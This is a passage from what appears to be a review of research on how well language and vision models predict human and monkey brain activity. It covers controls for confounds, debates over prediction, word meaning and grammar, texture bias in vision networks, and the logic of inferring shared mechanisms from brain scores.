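- Their activations had to predict brain activity better than a simple baseline and the best of eight controls.
- They had to reproduce the way brain areas relate to one another.
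- Removing one kind of information from the activations, such as grammatical boundaries, had to damage the matching predictions more than others.
- Their scores had to come close enough to the reliability of the brain recordings themselves.
- The result had to repeat across participants and recording sessions.

Jia combined the evidence into 146 final decisions, all negative. A strong result on one requirement could not make up for failing another.

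The rule is so strict that failing it is weak evidence against a match. The score to beat is the highest of eight noisy control scores, which will be inflated by luck. Some controls, such as activations for the same words in a different order, also contain a good deal of real information about the text. Jia acknowledges that the controls may remove some language-related signal.

A more basic problem is that only 35 of the 414 raw scores were above zero. In the rest, the model had not predicted brain activity, so there was no apparent match for the controls to explain. Jia's data included the Podcast recordings, in which other researchers found that GPT-2 XL predicted activity at many electrodes. Either those predictions depend on something that Jia's controls and splits removed, or Jia's processed version of the data was too limited to show them.

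Jia checked that the method could detect a match. An artificial signal added to the data passed, as did most comparisons between repeated recordings in one of the datasets. But when Jia substituted one Podcast listener's brain activity for a model's and compared it with another listener's, it failed the test of how brain areas relate. So there is little reason to expect a language model to pass that test on those recordings.

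The coverage is also narrow. One MEG dataset supplied 134 of the 146 decisions, and the largest of the six models had 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than current systems have. The controls that most often did best are harder to dismiss, because they included random numbers and the model's own activations shifted in time, neither of which lines up with the words the person was hearing.

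## Whether prediction, word meaning or grammar explains the match

Controls for timing and position remove much of the match between language models and brains, but in most datasets some of it remains. Researchers disagree about what explains the rest. People may predict upcoming words, as language models do, or brains and models may both represent what words mean or how grammar combines them. More than one of these explanations could be right, because a system that predicts words can also represent their meaning and grammar.

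### Next-word prediction as a shared goal

Predictive coding is the theory that the brain constantly predicts what it will perceive next and learns from its errors. Schrimpf and colleagues took the correlation between next-word accuracy and brain score as evidence that prediction shapes how people understand language. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery* (2024), Antonello and Huth reply that the correlation could arise even if the brain predicted nothing, because the features a model has to pick up to predict words well, such as parts of speech, topics and which noun a pronoun refers to, are useful for almost any language task.

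They tested this idea with fMRI recordings of five people who each listened to about five hours of podcast stories. They predicted the recordings from 97 representations, including fixed word lists, layers of GPT-2 and BERT, and layers of models that translate English or label parts of speech. Then they correlated each representation's brain score with three other measures:

| What the representation predicts | Correlation with brain score |
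|---|---|
| The next word | 0.85 |
| The other 96 representations | 0.86 |
| The activations of an English-to-German translation model | 0.78 |

For the second and third measures, they first compressed each representation to 20 numbers, so that longer ones had no advantage. The first two correlations do not differ significantly, so a representation's general usefulness correlates with its brain score about as well as next-word prediction does. The third correlation shows the flaw in the original inference. If a correlation with brain score revealed the brain's goal, it would also follow that English speakers listen in order to translate into German, yet none of the five listeners spoke fluent German. Because all these measures rise together, the experiment can't show that general usefulness is the cause either.

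Antonello and Huth then compared the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. Its later layers predict the next word better, and the last predicts it best, but brain scores peaked at around the ninth layer and then fell steeply. The last layer could still have captured something extra in a few brain areas, which would be enough to support predictive coding. To check, they fitted regressions on the ninth layer, the twelfth, and both together. The twelfth added nothing significant anywhere in the cortex.

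A defender of predictive coding could say that the brain predicts ideas rather than particular words, or that its predictions look nothing like the last layer of GPT-2. Antonello and Huth find the first suggestion plausible but ask its supporters to say what result would count against it. They also accept that fMRI may be too coarse to detect predictions. They conclude that brain scores do not support predictive coding, but they do not conclude that the theory is false.

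Yang and colleagues ran a related test on multilingual BERT with their brain recordings of people listening to *The Little Prince*. They hid each token of the text in turn and used the model's output stage to convert each layer's activations into a probability for the hidden token. They then calculated each layer's average surprisal, which is higher when the correct token has a lower probability. Surprisal fell through the layers and dropped sharply at the last one, but the middle layers had the best brain scores. The scores also did not follow the layers' dimensionality, which other researchers had proposed as an explanation. Dimensionality peaked at the tenth layer.

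This is fairly weak evidence against prediction as the explanation. Most layers had similar brain scores, so there was little variation to explain. The output stage was also trained only on the last layer, so its estimates for earlier layers may be poor.

### Brain signals before a word begins

The most direct evidence for prediction came from the podcast recordings, where Goldstein and colleagues found that a word's GloVe numbers predicted brain activity before the word began. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* that the signal could come from the language people were hearing.

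They first reproduced the early signal in MEG recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. The signal was stronger for words that GPT-2 XL had predicted correctly. Goldstein's team had reported the same difference, which makes sense if listeners anticipate predictable words.

But a regression can use the numbers for the next word to estimate a listener's brain response even if the listener predicts nothing. Suppose the listener has just heard "Sherlock" and the next word is "Holmes". The brain is responding to "Sherlock", but the regression can roughly estimate that response from the numbers for "Holmes", because the word before "Holmes" is often "Sherlock".

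To test whether this was enough to produce the effect, Schönmann and colleagues repeated the analysis but replaced the brain signal, first with the GloVe numbers for the word the narrator was saying at each moment, and then with the sound of the narration. Both times, an upcoming word's numbers predicted what came before it, and did so better if the word was predictable. Neither replacement can anticipate words, so these patterns must come from the language and the way the narrator spoke it.

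Goldstein's team had tried to rule this out by removing repeated pairs of words. When Schönmann and colleagues did the same, even random numbers assigned to each word still predicted the earlier sound. They also tried a more thorough correction, using a regression to predict each word's numbers from the previous word's and subtracting the prediction. The corrected numbers no longer predicted the earlier words' numbers but still predicted the earlier sound. The corrected numbers for "Holmes" still identify the word, so a regression can relearn which sounds usually come before it. Both corrections also failed on the original podcast story.

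In a second MEG dataset, 27 people heard computer-generated speech. The early signal was no stronger for predictable words, and the same was true of the sound. We would expect this if the signal reflects the stimulus, although there was also much less data per person.

In *Language Models*, a 2026 commentary on the study, Antonello calls this explanation the "mirage" pathway and agrees that the early signal is not compelling evidence of prediction. He and Huth had argued in an earlier paper that information about the next word might be in the brain for some reason other than prediction.

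Listeners may still predict upcoming words. Schönmann and colleagues point out that reading times and brain responses vary with how predictable a word is. These effects are less direct evidence of prediction, because they appear after the person has met the word and could reflect the effort of fitting it into the sentence. A better test would be whether brain activity before a word reveals more about it than the preceding speech does. Their MEG data did not pass this test, but noise lowers the score for the brain recording and not for the speech, so the data could easily fail even if listeners do predict. ECoG, which is less noisy, might give a clearer result.

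### What happens when the sentences change

In *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity*, Kauf and colleagues tested whether the match depends on word meaning or on grammar. They fitted a regression to predict people's brain responses from GPT-2 XL's activations for the original sentences in Pereira2018. Then they gave the model altered versions of the test sentences and used the new activations to predict brain responses to the originals. If the score stays high after an alteration, the match does not depend much on what the alteration removed.

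| What GPT-2 XL received | Raw score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| The original sentence | 0.35 | – |
| One pair of neighbouring words swapped | 0.32 | 8% |
| Three or more such swaps | 0.29 | 17% |
| The words in reverse order | 0.27 | 24% |
| Only the content words, such as nouns and verbs | 0.28 | 20% |
| Only the nouns | 0.21 | 42% |
| Only the function words, such as "in" and "that" | 0.06 | 83% |
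| A paraphrase | 0.31 | 11% |
| Another sentence from the same passage | 0.31 | 13% |
| Another sentence on the same topic | 0.11 | 68% |
| A random sentence from the dataset | 0.01 | 98% |

Reversing a sentence destroys its grammar but lowers the score by only a quarter, while removing the content words eliminates most of it. Length doesn't explain the low score of the function-word versions, since equally short lists of nouns scored 0.21. Kauf and colleagues conclude that the match depends mainly on what the words mean.

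They also consider another explanation: GPT-2 XL may partly work out the original sentence from its scrambled words. After a single swap, its last-layer activations still correlated at 0.95 with those for the original. Across all alterations and layers, the score fell less when the alteration changed the activations less, with a correlation of 0.72. A small drop may therefore mean that the alteration made little difference to the model, which would make it weaker evidence about what the brain represents.

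The sentences may also have made grammar look unimportant, because readers can usually guess who did what from the words alone. Kauf and colleagues suggest that future tests use sentences such as "The boy introduced the teacher to the girl", whose meaning changes when the people swap places.

The larger problem is that this study used shuffled splits on Pereira2018, which can put sentences from the same passage in both the training and test sets. A regression could then score well by using cues to which passage a sentence came from. Scrambled sentences, paraphrases and lists of nouns keep those cues, whereas function words and random sentences do not, so passage cues would produce much the same results as word meaning would.

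One of the study's own checks also suggests this. When the researchers fitted and tested the regression on lists of random words, with the earlier lists from the same passage as context, the score was unexpectedly high. The lists shared no meaning with what people had read, but lists from the same passage shared some context, which the regression could use to group them. Kauf and colleagues attribute the result to an unwanted interaction between the context and the way they split the data. When they left out the context, the overall pattern across the alterations was similar, but the regression could still use a sentence's topic to identify its passage.

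The same-passage score is also hard to interpret because about 54 per cent of the sentences in that condition kept their original activations. A test set often contained only one sentence from a passage, so there was no other sentence to exchange it with. With larger test sets, that share fell to 17 per cent, and the researchers report that their main findings held.

Studies with stricter splits provide better support for word meaning. When whole passages of Pereira2018 were held out, GloVe, which does not represent word order, accounted for much of what GPT-2 XL explained beyond sentence position and length. Yang and colleagues also found that fixed word lists did at least as well as multilingual BERT. They suggest that context might matter more with harder material than *The Little Prince*, which has fairly simple sentences and a mostly linear plot.

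### Grammar and the course of training

Mahowald and colleagues distinguish formal linguistic competence, which is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, from functional competence, which is using language to reason and act in the world. They expect models to resemble the brain's language network if both achieve formal competence through similar computations. If so, the match should improve while a model is learning the language, but improve little as it later acquires knowledge and reasoning.

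AlKhamissi and colleagues tested the eight models for this pattern at 34 stages of training. The match with the language network peaked early, while the models' knowledge and reasoning kept improving. The match tracked formal competence more closely than functional competence, and the researchers conclude that the formal aspects of language are the best model of the language network.

The timing complicates this conclusion. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026) point out in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* that brain scores in that study began to rise before formal competence did. Grammar therefore can't explain the first part of the rise, which must come from something the model learns sooner, perhaps which words occur in similar contexts.

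Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier studied the difference in prediction scores between the two hemispheres instead of the overall score. The left hemisphere is dominant for language in most people, but early encoding models predicted both sides about equally well, which puzzled researchers. In earlier work, the pair had found that larger models predict the left hemisphere better than the right, and that this advantage grows during training. To find out what a model is learning as the advantage develops, they used ten stages of OLMo-2 7B, an openly released model, from between 1 billion and about 4 trillion tokens of training. With each stage, they predicted the averaged brain activity of the English speakers in the *Little Prince* recordings, holding out one section at a time.

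At each stage they also tested the model's grammar by checking whether it gave the correct sentence in a pair the higher probability, as with "Whose hat should Tonya wear?" and "Whose should Tonya wear hat?" They tested arithmetic the same way, with statements such as 36 × 41 = 1476 and 36 × 41 = 1486, and also tested whether the model could tell matched brackets from mismatched ones.

The left-sided advantage appeared abruptly at around 10 billion tokens, as did the model's ability to choose a grammatical sentence over an ungrammatical one. The model also began to write well-formed text between 5 and 13 billion tokens. Its arithmetic developed differently. It learned to match brackets much earlier, and its scores on science questions, school maths problems and everyday reasoning improved mostly later.

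Many things improve during training, and with only ten stages two of them could easily coincide by chance. The French and Chinese results make this less likely. OLMo-2 learned mostly from English text, so its grammar in French and Chinese developed later and more slowly, and the left-sided advantage for listeners in those languages was also delayed. Two models from the Pythia family showed the same link in English. In the cerebellum, where the language area is on the right, the advantage appeared on the right.

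The advantage kept growing slightly after the model had learned grammar, so grammar may not account for all of it. A difference between hemispheres is also weak evidence about what produces the score they share. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier, citing Kauf and colleagues, warn against concluding that syntax alone drives brain scores.

### Models trained mostly on Chinese

If a match depends on what a model has learned about a language, it should be better for languages that the model has seen more of. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology*, tested this with the *Little Prince* recordings of 112 English, Chinese and French speakers. They compared Meta's LLaMA-2, whose training text was about 90 per cent English, with Baichuan2, a model of the same size and design whose training text was about 55 per cent Chinese. They also tested five other models, including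 the multilingual XLM-R. The scores below are shares of the noise ceiling:

| Model | English listeners | Chinese listeners | French listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Baichuan2 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| XLM-R | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Word rate and position can't easily explain the reversal between LLaMA-2 and Baichuan2, because they are the same for both models. The models' shared architecture can't explain it either. But the reversal doesn't show whether prediction, meaning or grammar is responsible, because a model trained on Chinese is better at all three in Chinese. Models did have higher brain scores for languages in which they predicted words better, with a correlation of 0.62, but Antonello and Huth's objection applies here too.

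Guo and colleagues used the same recordings as Yang and colleagues but found much higher scores. For multilingual BERT in English, they report a raw correlation of 0.172, more than four times any of Yang's averages for large brain networks. They analysed only language regions, which probably explains part of the gap.

The researchers also compared the three languages using a database of 195 grammatical features. English and French differ on 21 per cent of them, and English and Chinese on 48 per cent. Scores fell as the listeners' language became less like the model's main one, even after the researchers adjusted for the amount of training text. The inferior frontal gyrus is associated with grammar and the posterior temporal lobe with word meaning, and the drop was 2.3 times as steep in the inferior frontal gyrus as in the posterior temporal lobe.

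That would fit a match in which meaning carries over between languages but grammar does not. However, each slope is based on three languages, each scanned at a different site. Guo and colleagues treat the effect as a pattern to test on ten or more languages, and note that signal quality or cognitive control demands could also explain the difference between regions.

### Which explanations are compatible

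Antonello and Huth's account is compatible with explanations based on word meaning or grammar, because it explains how a model gets its features, not which of them the brain shares. It is also compatible with a brain that predicts, and conflicts only with the claim that a good brain score is evidence of prediction.

The explanations based on meaning and grammar conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies draw different contrasts. Kauf and colleagues compare word meaning with syntax, while AlKhamissi and colleagues compare knowledge of language with reasoning and knowledge of the world. Both conclusions would hold if a model matched the brain mainly through what it has learned about words. Mahowald and colleagues include patterns as well as rules in formal competence, and note that the brain's language network responds to how often particular words occur together.

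Word meaning may produce most of the score in both hemispheres, with grammar adding a smaller part, mainly on the left. This would explain why scores start to rise before a model has learned grammar and why the left-sided advantage appears when the model learns it. Repeating Kauf's alterations and measuring their effect on the asymmetry, as Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier suggest, could test this explanation. If it is right, scrambling the words should remove much of the left-sided advantage but leave most of the overall score, provided that the researchers hold out whole passages this time.

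## High scores alongside different behaviour in vision models

It is easier to change one feature of a picture without changing the others than to do the same with a sentence. An experimenter can put one animal's skin on another's outline, or move an object to a new background, and check whether people and models respond in the same way. Vision research also has the longest record of brain scores, so it has the clearest cases of models that predict brain activity well but recognise objects differently from people.

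In 2014, Yamins and colleagues reported that networks trained to classify objects predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys. According to Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, a network trained only to classify objects matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict them, which suggested that the need to recognise objects had shaped this part of the brain. Researchers later found that more accurate networks also predicted the neurons better, so it seemed that improving computer vision would be enough to produce better models of the brain.

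### Texture, shape and metamers

People identify objects mostly by shape, and adults classify line drawings as quickly as colour photographs. *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reviews evidence that most networks rely more on texture. In the best-known test, Geirhos and colleagues combined the outline of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant. People see a cat, but a network trained on ordinary photographs classified one such picture as an elephant with 64 per cent confidence, and "cat" was not among its top three answers. CORnet-S also classified mostly by texture, although its developers had called it the best current model of this visual pathway because of its Brain-Score results.

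A brain score can fail to reflect this difference because shape and texture are confounded in ordinary photographs, where cat-shaped things have cat fur. The same kind of confound is behind the mimic effect.

Developers can train networks to rely more on shape, but the networks may still not use shape as people do. Baker and colleagues showed networks silhouettes, which have no texture, and the networks recognised some of them. The networks did much worse when the researchers made the outlines jagged, which preserves the overall shape. Rearranging the parts of the silhouette, which destroys the overall shape but keeps many local pieces of outline, harmed the networks' performance less than jagged outlines did, but harmed people's more.

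In another experiment, people and networks learned to sort unfamiliar figures, either by shape or by a second feature such as the colour of one segment. People used shape, and could not learn to use some of the second features at all. The networks preferred those features, even when the researchers had first trained a network to prefer shape and then frozen 49 of its 50 layers. Bowers and colleagues conclude that a different training history does not explain the gap, although pretraining on one set of images covers only a small part of a person's visual history.

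Model metamers are artificial images that produce the same activations in a network as a natural image does. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues reported in 2023 that people often cannot recognise them. Any encoding model that uses those activations must predict the same brain response to the metamer and the natural image. If a person recognises only the natural image, their brain must respond differently to the two somewhere, and the encoding model will not predict that difference. The usual datasets contain no metamers, so this failure does not lower the encoding model's score.

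Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) note in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that people find metamers easier to recognise when they come from networks with adversarial training, in which developers train a network on images altered to fool it.

### Backgrounds in a Brain-Score dataset

In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) tested how much of a brain score comes from the objects in the pictures. They used Brain-Score's macaque recordings for 3,200 images, which show objects from eight categories on random backgrounds. Some images show the same object in the same pose on different backgrounds.

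The researchers fitted Brain-Score's regression to most of the images and kept 168 pairs for testing. They gave each network either the same image the monkey saw, as a control, or an image of the same object in the same pose on a different background. Across the four networks, changing the background reduced the variance explained by more than half. It should have made little difference if the score reflected object recognition.

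Random backgrounds stop a network from guessing the category from the scene, but a regression can still use the background to predict a neuron's response if the neuron responds to the background too. In that case the network was predicting something real about the monkey's brain, though not how it recognises objects. The new background may also have disturbed the network's representation of the object more than it would the monkey's. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but either is a problem for a score meant to measure object recognition. Malhotra and Bowers add that even the score that remained after the backgrounds were swapped could come from the object's texture.

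### Better classifiers, worse predictors

The link between models' accuracy and how well they match the brain has also weakened. In *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found that networks had become worse at predicting neurons' responses as they became more accurate on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. This held for all three sets of Brain-Score recordings they examined from the inferior temporal cortex.

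They then used recordings from two monkeys that had each seen 14 photographs in many different positions, which let them map which parts of a picture drove each neuron. The same trade-off appeared across 135 networks. One network with 74.3 per cent accuracy on ImageNet predicted the neurons as well as another with 84.9 per cent. In the maps, the neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and cues that go with faces, while the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks responded strongly to backgrounds, which may explain the trade-off. However, the electrodes were in areas chosen for their response to faces, and 28 photographs are a small sample of what a monkey can see.

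According to the 2025 review by Linsley and colleagues, the best scores on Brain-Score rose with networks' accuracy up to about 70 per cent, then fell. At that peak, the best networks explained roughly half of the variance in the neurons' responses. On the newer recordings, EVA-02, a 2023 model that outperformed people on a version of ImageNet, matched the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

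Ready-made models differ in many ways at once, so Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks themselves, varying the size of the network and the amount of data. Brain match levelled off instead of falling. The curve they fitted is

$$S = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$$

where $S$ is the score and $C$ is the amount of computation used in training, in units of $10^{13}$ operations. However much computation a developer adds, the score cannot pass 0.48.

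The networks' behaviour continued to improve. Gokce and Schrimpf compared which objects the networks and primates confused with one another, and found a curve of $1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$. This curve approaches a perfect match, but halving the remaining gap would take about 100,000 times as much computation. The researchers also warn that their curves may not hold beyond the range they tested.

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) reports that brain match rises with accuracy across 594 vision models, with a correlation of 0.53. The relationship is logarithmic, so the gains shrink as accuracy rises. The positive overall correlation is compatible with the findings above, because brain match could climb steeply among weak models and then flatten or dip among strong ones. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore good, but it is less clear that the best classifiers are getting worse as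 models of the brain.

Linsley's team partly reversed the decline. In an online game called ClickMe, people had marked the parts of a picture that show what the object is. The researchers trained six networks to classify objects and penalised them for relying on parts other than those people had marked. These networks predicted the activity of the monkeys' neurons significantly better than any of the others, even though they were trained without brain data. This counts in favour of brain scores, because the score rose when a network used more human-like features.

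### Decisions decoded from monkeys and networks

An ordinary brain score rises when a network predicts any part of a neuron's response, including its response to the background. Qian and colleagues compared only the activity that helps tell one category from another. They used recordings of 100 neurons from each of two monkeys in the same macaque dataset.

For each pair of categories, such as cars and planes, they found the weighted sum of a monkey's neural activity that best separated the two. This sum gives each image a position on a scale, called its decision variable. An obvious car lies far towards one end, and a car that is hard to tell from a plane lies near the middle. They did the same with each network's activations, then correlated the two sets of positions across the images in a category. The average over all categories and pairs is the decision variable correlation. It is high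 if the cars that lie closer to the planes on the monkey's scale also do so on the network's, even if one of the two is much more accurate overall.

The monkeys only looked at the pictures. Their "decisions" are what an ideal linear readout would produce from the recorded neurons.

Noise lowers any such correlation, so the researchers also split each monkey's neurons, and each network's units, into two halves. They divided the correlation between the two observers by the agreement between halves of the same observer. If the halves correlate at 0.5 and the two observers at 0.2, the corrected value is 0.4. The results were:

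| Comparison | Decision variable correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys with 43 networks trained on ImageNet | 0.29 |
| Monkeys with 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys with 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |

Among the 43 networks, the more accurate ones agreed less with the monkeys (correlation −0.70). Adversarial training, which makes metamers easier for people to recognise, did not increase this agreement.

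Earlier work by Geirhos and colleagues had found that training on larger datasets made networks' errors more like people's. They used Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two observers are right or wrong on the same images, beyond what chance would produce. Qian and colleagues point out that kappa can't be high when the observers differ much in accuracy. If $d$ is the difference, then

$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}$$

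A network that is 30 percentage points less accurate than a person therefore cannot score above 0.45, even if it makes decisions in a very similar way. Networks trained on more data are more accurate on distorted images, which raises this limit and could make them seem more human-like.

That does not explain the conflict with Gokce and Schrimpf, whose behavioural trend is based on choices that primates actually made. Two monkeys is also a small sample, and Qian and colleagues caution that planes and tables may not mean the same thing to a monkey as to a person.

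### The argument over controlled experiments

Bowers and colleagues conclude from the failures they review that researchers should run controlled experiments that change one feature at a time, instead of ranking networks by how well they predict. Brain-Score includes data from one such experiment, which compared photographs with line drawings and other altered images. But Brain-Score averages over the conditions, which hides the effects the experiment was designed to reveal.

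They also claim that networks explain almost no findings from psychology. One of their examples is uncrowding. People find it harder to tell whether the upper of two vertical lines is left or right of the lower one when a square surrounds the lines. Adding more squares makes the task easier again, apparently because people group the squares and see the lines separately. Standard networks do not show this effect. Some older psychological models explain such results, but they cannot take a photograph as input, so benchmarks exclude them.

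DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023), in *Let's move forward*, reply that a theory of vision has to work on images, and that a separate model for each illusion would cover almost none of the images people can see. They say that Bowers and colleagues offer no better alternative. They have also started to turn the disputed experiments into Brain-Score tests. In the first, on how people perceive the overall shape of objects, some networks already fell within the range expected of human data. Two of the other studies had tested networks without comparing them with people, and three had used measures such as reaction times, which networks have no standard way to predict. So for some of the alleged failures, nobody had yet properly compared networks with people. But the new tests will only address the criticism if they score the effect of each manipulation, rather than an average that hides it.

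Other researchers accept the failures in their replies but expect them to be temporary. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) point out that networks used to fail on distorted images, but some now match or outperform people on many of them. Some newer networks also prefer shape about as much as people do. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) say that the mismatch is widespread and growing, but blame the training data and objectives more than the architecture. Their main evidence is the improvement from the ClickMe training.

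In *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis but a language*, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue that the failure of today's networks can't refute neural network models in general. A large enough network can approximate any computation, so networks are better seen as a language in which researchers can state hypotheses about the brain. If so, a high score can't confirm neural network models in general either. It can only support the hypothesis that a particular network expresses, and controlled experiments are a good way to test that hypothesis.

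Some experiments do find humanlike behaviour in the networks. In another of the replies, De Vries and colleagues describe training one network to recognise objects and another to classify scenes. Only the object network sorted colours into categories like those people use, which suggests that learning about objects may help to produce human colour categories.

### Models from 2026

Newer models have closed some of these gaps. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) summarises evidence that the preference for texture depends on a network's architecture and training, and on whether it also learns from language. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tested the effect of language with pictures such as a car with the texture of a keyboard. Standard networks classified these pictures mostly by texture, but networks trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape.

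High brain scores are still a poor guide to the rest, as Höfling and colleagues found with Meta's V-JEPA 2 video models.

Building in some of the brain's structure may work better than relying on scale. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) describes a network whose early stages are modelled on successive visual areas. The researchers trained classifiers on several of these stages. The classifier that used the stage modelled on V2, the second visual area, behaved most like people. It also handled unusual images better than other networks with the same architecture, and its choices and mistakes were closer to people's.

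## When a match with the brain is evidence of a shared mechanism

Vision networks can predict neurons' responses well and still recognise objects by their texture, so a network can score highly using a different mechanism from the brain's. Researchers still often infer a shared mechanism from a high score. Guest and Martin argue that this inference is a logical mistake.

### Why the inference doesn't run backwards

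Most researchers would accept that if a model does what people do (Q), it will correlate with people's brain activity or behaviour (P). Guest and Martin write this as Q → P. But researchers tend to start from P and conclude Q, which is an invalid inference called affirming the consequent. Similarly, a wet street doesn't prove that it has rained, because someone may have washed it.

The inference would work if only the brain's mechanism could produce the correlation. Guest and Martin appeal to multiple realizability, the principle that very different mechanisms can perform the same function. For example, a program that adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time prints 5,050, and so does a program that multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result.

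Brain comparisons look at more than the output, which should help, because the first program passes through a series of running totals that the second never computes. But a fitted regression can hide this difference. When $n$ is 100, the first program's total just before its last step is 4,950. If we ran both programs for many values of $n$, a regression could predict that total perfectly from the second program's numbers, because it always equals $n(n+1)/2 - n$. The second program would then appear to match exactly a step that it doesn't take.

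Guest and Martin also point out that researchers apply the reversed rule selectively. If correlating with human data implied doing what humans do, then a model that failed to do what humans do could not correlate with human data. Image networks fail in very unhuman ways on adversarial images. For example, a network can label a photograph of a panda a gibbon after changes too small for a person to notice. Researchers respond that the network needs different training or an extra component, not that it never matched human data on ordinary photographs. Similarly, they don't count a model's superhuman memory as evidence that it works differently from a person.

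An argument from analogy can be sound only if some known fact supports it. Guest and Martin borrow an example from the philosopher John Norton. A chemist who measures the melting point of one sample of an element can generalise to every sample, because elements are uniform. The same measurement on a piece of wax doesn't generalise, because different waxes contain different substances. To infer a shared mechanism from a brain score, we would need to know that systems that predict brain activity usually share the brain's mechanism. Nobody knows this, because the field is still trying to discover the brain's mechanisms.

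It also matters whether the claim is about an algorithm or the physical steps that carry it out. A programmer can know exactly what a program does without knowing how the processor runs it, including whether the processor runs some instructions early in case they are needed, as modern ones often do. Two systems could therefore share an algorithm but carry it out through different physical steps. Language models and brains have different hardware, so the interesting claim is that they share an algorithm.

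### How far a match should change our minds

Scientists seldom prove anything by deduction, though. *Is Polya's Fundamental Principle Fundamentally Flawed?* illustrates the fallacy of affirming the consequent with Socrates, who is always in a foul mood when he rises early. His foul mood doesn't prove that he rose early, but most real reasoning involves learning from experience, where evidence can support a conclusion without proving it. Guest and Martin partly accept this. They don't recommend using deductive rules for inductive problems, and they note that inference to the best explanation has the same logical form as the fallacy.

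Bayes' rule shows how much support a match gives. Suppose we think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model shares the brain's mechanism for some task. We then learn that it has a high brain score. Suppose also that a model with the mechanism has a 90 per cent chance of scoring that high, and a model without it has an 80 per cent chance. (These numbers are only illustrative.) The new probability is

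$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.18}{0.82} \approx 0.22$$

The high score has raised our estimate from 20 to 22 per cent. Now take a harder test, which a model with the mechanism passes 60 per cent of the time and a model without it only 10 per cent of the time:

| Test | Chance of passing with the mechanism | Chance of passing without it | Estimate after a pass | Estimate after a failure |
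|---|---|---|---|---|
| High brain score | 90% | 80% | 22% | 11% |
| Harder test | 60% | 10% | 60% | 10% |

A model with the right mechanism is less likely to pass the harder test than to get a high brain score, but passing is much better evidence of the mechanism because the test is hard to pass without it. The strength of the evidence depends only on the ratio of the chance of passing with the mechanism to the chance of passing without it, which is 1.125 for the brain score and 6 for the harder test. People can therefore agree on how strong the evidence is even if they disagree about the starting figure of 20 per cent.

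A failure on the easy test is more informative than a pass, since it nearly halves the estimate. If the field ignores failures, as Guest and Martin say it does, it loses that evidence. Repeating the easy test doesn't help much, because one confound can produce a high score on every dataset, so the scores are rarely independent. If ten high scores were independent, they would raise the estimate to about 45 per cent.

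The hard part is estimating how often a model without the mechanism would pass the test. For some tests, such models would clearly pass often. For example, a baseline that contained no words matched GPT-2 XL when researchers used shuffled splits. For other tests, nobody has yet thought of the confound, so the estimate will be too low. Guest and Martin raise a similar problem for inference to the best explanation, which works only if there are good explanations to choose from.

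The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if it would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were false. In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), she discusses an experiment in which people and networks learned to classify objects. The correct category depended on how each object's parts were arranged. The networks seemed to do as well as people until the researchers rearranged the parts, for instance by moving an upper part below another. People then changed their answers, but the networks did not.

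Jeffrey Bowers, one of the researchers whose work Mayo was discussing, replied with a more recent example. Centaur, a model of human behaviour, predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. But when Bowers and colleagues changed the material, Centaur could often recall 256 digits in a memory task in which people manage about seven. It would also give responses with a one-millisecond reaction time if asked. According to Bowers, an editor at *Nature* declined to publish the criticism, partly because Centaur's developers had acknowledged that it was not a theory and should not be expected to hold in extreme situations. Bowers answered that it is not extreme to expect a model of human memory to have a limited short-term memory.

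### Sentences that drive or suppress the language network

Using an encoding model to choose the stimuli is a harder test of the model. A regression that relies on accidental patterns in ordinary sentences may fail when researchers use it to search for sentences that produce extreme responses. Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, following similar work on the visual system of monkeys.

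Five people read 1,000 unrelated six-word sentences in a scanner. For each sentence, the researchers averaged the response of the left-hemisphere language network across voxels and people. They fitted a ridge regression to predict this average from the activations at layer 22 of GPT-2 XL. On held-out sentences, the predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38, against a noise ceiling of 0.56.

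Next, they used the regression to predict the response to about 1.8 million sentences from large collections of text. They picked the 250 with the highest predicted responses, called drive sentences, and the 250 with the lowest, called suppress sentences. "Turin loves me not, nor will" is a drive sentence, and "We were sitting on the couch" is a suppress sentence. Three new people then read all 500, mixed at random with the original 1,000.

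The drive sentences produced a response 85.7 per cent higher than the original sentences did, and the suppress sentences produced one 97.5 per cent lower. Four more people read the sentences in blocks of a single type. Their differences were smaller, at 12.9 per cent higher for the drive sentences and 56.6 per cent lower for the suppress sentences.

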